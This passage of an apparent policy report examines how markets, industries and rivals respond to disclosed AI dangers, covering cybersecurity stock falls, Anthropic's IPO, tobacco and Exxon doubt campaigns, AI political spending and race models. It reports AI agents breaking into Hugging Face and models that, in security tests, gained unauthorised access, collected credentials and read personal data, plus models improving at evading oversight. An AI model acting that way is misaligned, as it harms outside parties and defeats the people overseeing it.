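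Fortune published late on Thursday evening, so American investors could not trade on the news until Friday. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell at once, but early accounts disagree about how far. Wallstreetcn's *AI's Next Shock* (2026) gave prices from around the market's opening. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, reporters for Oninvest, relayed Bloomberg's figures for the day's lows and for a somewhat later time. The news site NCT relayed CNBC's figures for the day.

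| Fall on 27 March | Around the open | Day's low (Bloomberg) | Later (Bloomberg) | Day (CNBC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 6.0% | 7.8% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 4.6% | 8.2% | 6.6% | about 6% |
| Zscaler | 4.7% | 9.5% | not given | about 6% |

The reported falls differ mostly because they were measured at different times. Fortune's own range, in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026), was 5% to 11% across seven companies, with no time of day given. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares across the industry, was down 6.1% when Bloomberg reported on it. It closed down 4.5%, its lowest close since November 2023, according to AllMind's *Cybersecurity Companies' Stocks Fall as Anthropic Tests Powerful New Model*.

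The whole market was also falling. Schwab Network's *Friday's Final Takeaways* (2026) linked the week's losses to the US–Iran war, and ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026) put that day's fall in the S&P 500 index of large American companies at about 1%. The fund's abnormal return was about −3.5% if it normally moves in step with the index, or −3% if it normally moves one and a half times as far. Either way, the war does not explain most of the loss.

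### Who lost money, and why

The stocks that fell were those of companies whose products Mythos might replace. Anthropic was not publicly traded, so it had no stock price to fall. Nolan attributed the drop to worries that better AI would reduce demand for traditional security software, which is a fear of competition.

A product launch a month earlier supports that reading. In February, Anthropic added a tool to Claude that scans code for security flaws. The launch included no warning about a dangerous model, yet Calcalistech reported that CrowdStrike fell 8%, Okta 9.2% and the Global X fund 4.9%. Investors reacted to a useful new tool about as strongly as they later did to "unprecedented cybersecurity risks".

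Some analysts thought the investors who sold in March had drawn the wrong conclusion, since a more dangerous internet ought to bring security companies more business. Todd Weller of the investment bank Stephens told Bloomberg that the market was "misinterpreting the news". PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* (2026) reports that another analyst expected a real threat to increase the need for security experts.

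The shares fell again two days after Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would withhold the model. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that Zscaler closed down 11.4% on 9 April and CrowdStrike 7.5%, although CrowdStrike was among the companies with access to Mythos. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) described losses across the software industry. By 21 May investor sentiment had reversed, and Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026) credited the model with setting off the cybersecurity sector's best rally on record. The danger may have raised security companies' expected sales. Investors did not make it harder for Anthropic to build its next model during either the fall or the rally.

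### DeepSeek and Z.ai

The largest AI shock to share prices came from a disclosure that was not about danger. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Investors reacted a week later, on 27 January, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the largest one-day loss in stock market history.

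*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared closing prices on 24 and 27 January 2025. Nvidia fell 17.0% and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, while the S&P 500 lost only 1.5% and Meta, which develops AI models itself, rose 1.9%. Investors had heard that companies could train good models cheaply, and they concluded that demand for chips would be lower than they had thought. They were wrong, at least over the next year, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in spring 2025 to $82 billion in spring 2026.

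Eighteen months later another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was nearly as good as the best American models but not unusually cheap. The S&P 500 again lost 1.5%. This time Moonshot's Chinese rivals lost the most, with Z.ai down 35.1% and MiniMax down 17.1%. Taboga warns that both periods contained other major news and treats the figures as descriptive, but the pattern makes sense if investors were considering which companies would lose customers to the new model.

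A month earlier, Z.ai's shares had risen more than 30% in Hong Kong on Monday 15 June, the first trading day after the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, noted that Z.ai had also just released a new model, GLM-5.2, so the order can't explain the whole rise. But Z.ai clearly saw the order as an opportunity, since it advertised its models as ones that no government could withdraw. If investors responded to the order, they moved money towards a developer outside its reach, and restraint on Anthropic made capital cheaper for a competitor.

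### The disclosures of July and September

OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September came much closer to giving investors information about danger alone, but their effects are harder to study. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares. The nearest substitutes were futures contracts on their expected share prices, which traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. Taboga cautions that few people trade these contracts and that their prices may be unreliable. OpenAI's contract had also fallen 5.0% and Anthropic's 1.8% around the release of Kimi K3, days before the July disclosure, so the effects of the release and the disclosure would be hard to separate in an event study.

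The timing of Anthropic's stock-market listing may be a sign of fear. On 2 September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company could publish its prospectus for investors as early as the following week. Coxon then resigned, and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company defended its safety testing in response. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October. The warnings may have contributed to the wait, but regulators also review such filings, and Axios had given only the earliest possible date.

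Anthropic's conduct before the listing does not suggest that it expected investors to reward a slower company. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and said it would not release a powerful internal model, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it was not slowing development broadly. In September it advertised that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. This may be because better safeguards made fewer mistakes, but customers and investors would like the change in any case.

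### Anthropic's offering

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO prospectus described risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models were getting better at evading oversight. It also reported that four models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and read someone's personal information.

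Several warnings described how danger could cost shareholders money. A serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. The company was still fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a national security risk. Investors had known since June that Washington could take away the company's best products, a point Roytburg (2026) made in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* four days after the order.

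Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company. In his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down unilaterally and would lose to its rivals unless its models could take over AI research. A long list of risks is also weak evidence of alarm, because American investors can sue if a prospectus omits a material risk. Companies therefore list everything, and investors expect them to.

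Investors wanted Anthropic's shares. The company had planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78 each, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). On 18 November it set the price at $83 and increased the number to 980 million, raising about $81 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) put the resulting valuation at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. Excluding the new money, the valuation rose by nearly half during a summer and autumn of alarming disclosures.

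The sceptics Krudy interviewed had financial concerns, not fears of extinction. Will Hobbs of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald thought the price was too high given the unknowns about competition and market size, and the billionaire investor Ken Fisher thought buyers often do better by waiting.

The offering shows that danger information did not cut Anthropic off from capital. The disclosures may still have affected the price, since nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. A company whose revenue is growing quickly can sell its shares above the planned range even if investors discount them substantially for risk.

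### Why nuclear utilities lost value

Investors have punished an industry for danger before. In *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices* (1983), Hill and Schneeweis found that shares in American utilities with nuclear plants did worse after the accident than shares in those without. Fields and Janjigian found the same pattern among American utilities after Chernobyl in *The Effect of Chernobyl on Electric-Utility Stock Prices* (1989), although the reactor was in the Soviet Union and had a different design.

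The Japanese evidence is closest to the argument about capital. TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, lost more than four-fifths of its market value within a month, but that could simply reflect the cost of the accident. Kawashima and Takeda's *The Effect of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident on Stock Prices of Electric Power Utilities in Japan* (2012) also examined the country's other utilities and found that shares in those that owned reactors fell further than shares in those that did not. The reactor owners' shares also became riskier overall and more sensitive to the wider market, and investors normally demand a higher return for that sensitivity. So fear probably raised the cost of capital for companies that had not had an accident.

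Liability was one reason for investors' fear. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage without limit, even if it was not at fault, and tens of thousands of evacuees could show exactly what they had lost. American law capped liability, so investors there probably worried more about regulation, and rightly, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could impose new requirements on every reactor it licensed. A meltdown also brought shareholders no good news about what reactors could do, whereas an AI agent that breaks into other companies is plainly very capable.

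AI companies have faced less of this pressure so far. The people harmed by an AI system are often hard to identify, and few have obtained damages. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures of the companies involved. The disclosures covered half of these incidents, and the results suggested that companies updated their disclosures only where someone could hold the company to account.

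Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for the same thing in share prices, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025. Shen sorted the articles by type of AI risk and tested whether shares that were sensitive to each type of news earned higher returns, as they should if investors want compensation for bearing that risk. Only the type labelled misinformation was reliably linked to higher returns, at about 0.5% a month, and its peaks were mostly news about AI laws and government policy. Shen could not test stories about unsafe or failing AI systems separately because they did not form a distinct type of news. The data end before the incidents of 2026, but they suggest that investors worry more about government action than about the behaviour of AI systems.

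### Does danger attract money?

Anthropic's critics think its warnings advertise its products, and the warnings could also attract investors. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported this charge of "doom marketing" in June, after Anthropic suggested a slowdown within days of filing confidentially to go public.

Information about AI capabilities does seem to attract money. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* examined 29 releases of frontier models and found that companies whose shares tend to rise with AI did better than others around those dates. The Mythos draft contained capability information as well as the warning. The critics are right only if the warning added value beyond that information, and neither the release study nor the price of Anthropic's offering can show that it did. The break-in at Hugging Face is hard for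 the critics to explain, because it showed that OpenAI's agents were skilled hackers but also that the company couldn't contain them, which would give a bank reason to be wary.

A weaker but more convincing version of the claim is that a company can profit from looking careful in an industry people think is dangerous. Ortutay points out that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, and that the size of the risk is in some ways its main selling point. Such a company gains from publicity about the danger in general but loses from an accident of its own, much as a security firm gains from other people's break-ins.

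### Telling the two fears apart

Anthropic's listing makes better tests possible. If OpenAI discloses another escape that reveals no new capability, a negative abnormal return for Anthropic would suggest that investors expect regulation of the whole industry, as they did with Japan's other nuclear utilities, while a positive one would suggest that they expect customers to switch to Anthropic. The share prices of software and security companies provide a further check, since news of a containment failure is unlikely to lower them unless investors think it reveals a stronger competitor.

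Insurance premiums would give clearer evidence than share prices. An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits pays out when the system does harm, but loses nothing when the system takes customers from another software company. A jump in premiums after a disclosure would therefore point to fear of danger. Higher interest rates on a developer's bonds would be weaker evidence, because lenders also lose if competition bankrupts the borrower.

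The best evidence that investor fear had led to restraint would be a developer stating in its accounts or a filing that it had cancelled a chip order or postponed a training run because raising money had become too expensive. A fall in share price alone would do little to slow a company that had already raised what it needed.

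## Industry campaigns to cast doubt on disclosed dangers

Developers, legislators and investors will hold back only if they believe the danger is real. A company can keep selling a product after its dangers are disclosed, as long as it persuades people that those dangers are still in doubt. Tobacco companies did this for more than 40 years. AI fits this pattern less well, because its developers often announce the danger themselves, and the people who dispute it are mostly investors, officials and other technology companies.

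### Manufactured doubt and honest scepticism

Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by interested parties to make an established danger look uncertain. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared campaigns by the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed global warming. They counted 28 tactics. All five campaigns attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited respected people, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and tried to influence government.

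Goldberg and Vandenberg think these five tactics together are the strongest sign that doubt is manufactured. But they examined only organisations with a known record of deception, so they can't show how often honest people use the same tactics. Scientists routinely criticise each other's study designs, and anyone who wants to change a law tries to influence government.

It is more telling if sceptics hide who pays them, or deny in public what they accept in private. It is also telling if no possible evidence would satisfy them, as when they answer every study by asking for a different kind of study and never risk promising to accept the result of a particular trial. Even these tests can mislead, since honest groups sometimes protect their donors' privacy and employees of one company can sincerely disagree.

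### Tobacco, from the first evidence to the settlement

*Social Studies of Science and denialism* dates the first solid published evidence against smoking to 1950. By 1953 other researchers had produced tumours in mice with condensed cigarette smoke. The Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) recounts that the heads of the major American tobacco companies met that December and agreed on a common strategy with help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million Americans. They told readers that there was no proof cigarettes caused lung cancer, promised to cooperate with public health authorities and announced a committee to fund research.

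Some of their own scientists already thought otherwise. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A British American Tobacco scientist who had visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada reported in 1958 that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer.

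The research committee helped sustain doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. Its scientific head, Clarence Cook Little, said that statistics could not prove anything until scientists understood in detail how cancer develops. He also refused to fund animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals. Scientists could not ethically make people smoke for 30 years to see who died, so no feasible study would have satisfied him. In a 1989 survey, only one in six scientists funded by the committee's successor thought their work had anything to do with smoking and health. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes how industry lawyers helped choose the projects.

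The best-known evidence of intent is a 1969 proposal from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which contains the sentence "Doubt is our product". According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the author was probably a marketing supervisor, who wanted to print arguments about smoking and disease inside cigarette advertisements. The company tested such advertisements for its Kool brand. A related document called the link between smoking and cancer a "false conviction", so the marketers may have believed their own case, even if others at the company knew it was misleading the public.

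In May 1994 an anonymous source calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages of internal documents, mostly from Brown & Williamson, to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. *The Cigarette Papers* describes what the documents revealed about the company's conduct over more than 30 years. The leak showed what the company had known, which was useful to people suing it. Most Americans learned little about the danger from the leak because they already believed that smoking caused cancer.

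Mississippi filed the first of the state lawsuits in the same month as the leak, after long preparation, so the leak did not start the litigation. But the companies' position weakened quickly. In 1997 Philip Morris conceded to the Senate that smoking was addictive under some definitions. In 1998 it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The settlement also dissolved three of the industry's research bodies, including the successor to Little's committee.

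### How long doubt delayed restraint

| Year | Event | Years after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | The Surgeon General concludes that smoking causes lung cancer in men | 14 |
| 1965 | Congress requires a warning on cigarette packets | 15 |
| 1971 | Cigarette advertising leaves radio and television | 21 |
| 1973 | Consumption per adult starts to fall every year | 23 |
| 1998 | The companies settle with 46 states | 48 |
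| 2017 | The companies begin to run court-ordered corrections | 67 |

After a judge found against the tobacco companies in 2006, they used appeals to delay the court-ordered corrective advertisements for 11 years, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

The industry's campaign caused only part of this delay. In 1954, 83% of Americans told Gallup they had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% believed it. By 1966 more than 60% of smokers agreed that the link was unproved because it was "only based on statistics", which was Little's argument. But smokers had their own reasons to doubt, and nicotine made it hard for them to act on what they believed. Many magazines depended on cigarette advertising and wrote little about the danger. In the early 1960s the health secretary did not think it was the federal government's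 job to tell people to stop smoking.

The industry's political influence was easier to see. The 1965 law required only a warning that smoking "may be" hazardous, although the Surgeon General had been much more certain the year before. It also barred the Federal Trade Commission for four years from regulating cigarette advertising.

Doctors were much harder to mislead. In a 1954 survey of Massachusetts physicians, most, including 55% of the smokers, believed heavy smoking might lead to lung cancer. The share of American physicians who smoked fell from 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964. They could judge the studies for themselves, and many had seen patients with lung cancer.

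Grünenthal's denials that its sedative thalidomide was dangerous failed with everyone within days. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company that he suspected the drug of causing severe malformations in babies. Grünenthal disputed his evidence and resisted withdrawing the drug. A newspaper reported his suspicions on 26 November, and the company took thalidomide off the West German market within about a day. The malformations were unmistakable and appeared months after the mothers took the drug, whereas lung cancer from smoking takes decades to develop. Doctors could also prescribe other sedatives.

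### What Exxon's scientists predicted

The oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, is the clearest case of private knowledge contradicting public claims, because its scientists made forecasts that other people could check. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every temperature projection they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. The 16 projections predicted an average of 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matched independent researchers' models within the margin of error.

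Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, were consistent with the temperatures that followed. Some graphs contained several projections for different levels of emissions. If each graph or table counts once, the result is ten out of 12, or 83%. Supran and his co-authors also calculated a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. The projections from models that the company's scientists built or ran averaged 72%. Projections by James Hansen, the NASA scientist who warned Congress about global warming in 1988, scored between 38% and 66%.

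In public, however, Exxon's executives expressed doubt about climate science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still stressed uncertainty about what was driving climate change.

The company's scientists published some of these projections in journals, so not all of its research was secret. Nobody in 1982 could have known how accurate the forecasts would be. But the company's own results gave it no more reason for doubt than other scientists had, and its executives expressed far more doubt. Two of the three authors have advised plaintiffs in climate lawsuits, though anyone can compare the projections with the temperature record.

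### A warning from 2018

In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum considered whether companies might one day use the tobacco industry's methods to dispute the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He found little sign of it at the time. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and of 45 projects working towards general AI, only two dismissed the risks.

Baum did see hints of other motives. Some academics remembered how earlier hype had ended in funding cuts and wanted to protect their field's reputation. Executives such as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had commercial reasons to present software as harmless. Baum thought scepticism could become a political tool once regulation threatened profits, and that a company might publicly dispute the danger even if its own researchers took it seriously, as ExxonMobil had done with climate change.

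AI companies did not unite when regulation became a threat. In July 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body to test models before release. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were more afraid that a few companies would control the technology, so they disagreed with Amodei about which danger mattered most. Huang has a commercial interest in AI spreading widely because he sells chips to almost everyone, but his fear of concentrated power may still be sincere.

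In the 1966 survey, well over half of smokers thought most people would not accept that cigarettes were harmful until the tobacco industry admitted it. AI developers have made that kind of admission, and it ought to be persuasive because people rarely invent bad news about their own products. Critics have therefore tried to show that the admission helps the developers' business.

### Regulatory capture

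David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI adviser and now chairs his science council, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by using fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported that Sacks expected any AI regulator to create long queues of models waiting for approval. (The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences.) Another investor, Gavin Baker, had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might eventually be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Baker's claim is weak evidence because he was repeating what unnamed people had told him.

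Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, supports his claim, because its heavier duties fall only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A newcomer could therefore reach the frontier without meeting the same requirements as Anthropic until its revenue passed that threshold. Sacks's charge would better fit a law that required government approval for every advanced model, whatever the size of its developer.

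Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chips and distillation both help Chinese companies build models that anyone can download, and those models compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic would therefore gain from some of the rules it supports, whatever its reasons.

Kahn pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that regulation need not end competition, but the comparison is of limited use for an industry with only a few leading companies.

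Even if Sacks is right about regulatory capture, the danger may still be real, just as fire is dangerous even though companies that make fire extinguishers profit from fire regulations.

### Does scepticism about AI pass the tests?

Sacks went further on 16 September 2026, when he said that "the hoax" was the idea that humanity would go extinct (White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*). A hoax is a deliberate deception, and there is little evidence of one. A week earlier, Jacob Coxon had quit his job at Anthropic over the danger.

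Doubting that AI will cause human extinction is more reasonable than doubting that smoking caused lung cancer was in 1954. Researchers could then compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can collect such figures on human extinction, so an estimate like Evan Hubinger's, of more than 10% within a decade, rests on judgement. But a sceptic who will accept only a catastrophe as proof is asking for evidence that would come too late. It would be fair to ask Sacks which smaller incident would change his mind.

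Doubt about the break-ins is much harder to defend. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion before OpenAI announced it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for someone to be held accountable, which would be odd if the intrusion were another company's marketing stunt.

No leaked document shows that Sacks, Huang or Zuckerberg privately accepts what he disputes in public. The lack of such a document is only weak evidence that they are sincere, because the tobacco industry kept its secrets for decades.

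Alex Bores criticized OpenAI for lobbying against audits. OpenAI was not denying the danger, so its lobbying resembles a tobacco tactic other than manufacturing doubt. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document which showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary codes were ineffective and promoted them to prevent binding rules. OpenAI likewise responded to Bores by pointing to voluntary safeguards. But when its safeguards failed again in September, it told the public within days, which a company that wanted only the appearance of safety would have had good reason not to do.

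### Hidden money in the 2026 elections

The test of hidden funding matters most for the AI industry's political spending. Much of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants rapid development and lighter regulation. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described the aims of the network's side as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

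The largest known gifts to these groups came from individuals, although Stan called the groups "backed by OpenAI". NOTUS reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $12.5 million each. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of Public First, a rival network that supports AI safety rules.

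Both networks include nonprofits that do not have to name their donors. In February, Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that Public First Action, which supports regulation, had raised nearly $50 million and that Anthropic was its only disclosed donor. Outsiders could not trace the other $30 million or so. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarised an investigation by The Intercept, which reported that Leading the Future, on the opposing side, sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

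A group can help elect a candidate without making any claim about whether AI is safe, so hidden political money isn't proof that anyone is manufacturing doubt. The money can still weaken restraint by making legislators afraid to propose it. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI bill in New York. He lost in June, though he told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

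Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on those races and still held $34 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributed the industry groups' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans the groups backed lost, including the one they had spent the most on, in South Carolina. Democrats won both chambers, so many of these candidates might have lost anyway. The attack on Bores may have been meant to frighten other legislators, but they still proposed stricter bills within a month of the election.

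In September, 78% of Americans saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity, almost twice the share who blamed cigarettes for lung cancer in 1954. The questions are too different for a close comparison, but doubt has clearly not helped the AI industry as it helped the tobacco industry. Republican leaders who resisted legislation mainly argued that China would not pause, which can persuade even people who accept the danger.

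### The sceptics' best case

The sceptics are right that AI developers profit from seeming powerful. A tobacco company gained nothing by admitting that cigarettes kill, because customers did not want them to be deadly. But a company that warns that its model can break into almost any network also advertises the model's capability to customers, investors and generals. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. The warnings did not prevent that growth, though they may not have caused any of it.

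Talk of superintelligence may also distract governments. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that such talk is deliberately used for political ends and that political energy now goes toward speculative future systems. Delangue made a related objection when people blamed an agent for a break-in as if no person were responsible. A company that describes its software as a rogue agent can make the results of its own carelessness seem beyond its control.

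Vice President JD Vance put the simplest objection to the developers: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." They reply that a rival would continue if they stopped, which may be true but also serves their interests.

Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are good marketing. He blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, which he thought was making business difficult for AI companies and feeding opposition to data centres. Both views can be right only if the warnings help Anthropic while hurting the industry as a whole. That is possible, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, but opposition to data centres could also hurt Anthropic, which needs them.

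The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that developers invented the danger, because other companies suffered the break-ins and outside evaluators have examined the agents' behaviour. It also contradicts the claim that the warnings are simply a sacrifice, since the companies gain prestige from them and might gain from some of the rules they propose. The evidence can't settle how likely extinction is. Sacks's prediction about capture will remain untested until the United States has a licensing law and it is clear whether new developers reach the frontier under it.

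## What rivals infer about each other: formal models of disclosure in a race

A competitor can believe a warning about AI and still speed up, because the announcement that describes the danger often also shows how close the race is. Game theorists have tried to work out when this happens. Their models reduce a race to a few numbers, so they can see which assumptions lead to caution and which to recklessness.

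### The curse of too much information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that many later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner then switches on its AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

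A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much worse it considers a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

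Armstrong and his co-authors compared teams that knew nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that knew only their own and teams that knew everyone's. Complete ignorance was the safest. At maximum enmity, teams that knew only their own capability took less risk than teams that knew everyone's, which the authors called "the curse of too much information". At lower levels of enmity, they found that the order of these two could reverse.

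### A race that luck can decide

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it. (Their article is the published successor to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.) Two states compete for a dangerous military technology. Each has a capability x, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum, and chooses its safety s. Its performance is k = x − s, and its chance of winning is:

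chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Decisiveness, m, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Two states with equal performance each have a 50% chance. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance rises to 55% when m is 2 and to 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, a state with even the smallest lead becomes certain to win, as in the older model.

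The payoffs are also the same as before, with enmity written as η. State 1 therefore expects to get:

s₁ × (chance that state 1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × (chance that state 2 wins)

Cutting safety makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When two states are equally capable and know it, a tiny cut in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs to that state. The added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by half the size of the cut, because it wins half the time. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(ηm), and if that value exceeds 1, both states choose complete safety.

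With an enmity of 0.9, two equal states face no risk of disaster when m is 2, a 63% risk when m is 6, and an 89% risk when m is 20. News that the race is tied is therefore harmless when m is low and luck largely decides the winner, but very dangerous when m is high and a small lead is decisive.

### A leader at 0.95

The effect of disclosure is clearest when decisiveness is so high that the better performer always wins. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 0.9 and the leader's capability is 0.95.

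If each state knows only its own capability, it does best to set safety at x/(1 + η). The leader chooses 0.95/1.9 = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Because the leader doesn't know its rival's capability, it chooses the same level whatever that capability is.

Now suppose both states' capabilities become public and the rival's turns out to be 0.77. If the leader kept its safety at 0.5, its performance would be 0.45. The rival could beat that with a safety level just under 0.32. Winning that way would be worth about 0.32 to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the rival would overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety until overtaking no longer benefits the rival. That level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, or 0.18/0.9 = 0.2. The leader's performance is then 0.75, and the rival could match it only by cutting its own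 safety to 0.02. That would be worth 0.02 to the rival, the same as letting the leader win.

If the rival's capability turns out to be 0.05, the gap is 0.90 and the leader can afford complete safety.

| What the leader knows | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability | 0.95/1.9 = 0.5 | 50% |
| The rival is at 0.77 | 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 | 80% |
| The rival is at 0.05 | 0.90/0.9 = 1 | 0% |

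For this leader, disclosure raises the risk if the rival is above 0.50 and lowers it if the rival is below. Averaged over every weaker rival the leader might have, the risk is about 47% with disclosure, slightly lower than without it.

High decisiveness alone is therefore not enough to make public information the riskier kind. Capability also has to matter enough compared with cutting corners, which in the model means that the range of possible capabilities has to be wide. With the same enmity and the better performer always winning, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks for two competitors:

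| Highest possible capability | Each knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% |

When the range of possible capabilities is wide, a very capable leader that can't see its rival will assume the rival is probably far behind and take full precautions. Disclosure can then only make the leader less careful, by revealing that the rival is close. Without disclosure, a disaster requires both competitors to be weak, because the winner must have low capability, but with disclosure they only have to be close to each other, which is more common.

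### Why lower decisiveness reverses the result

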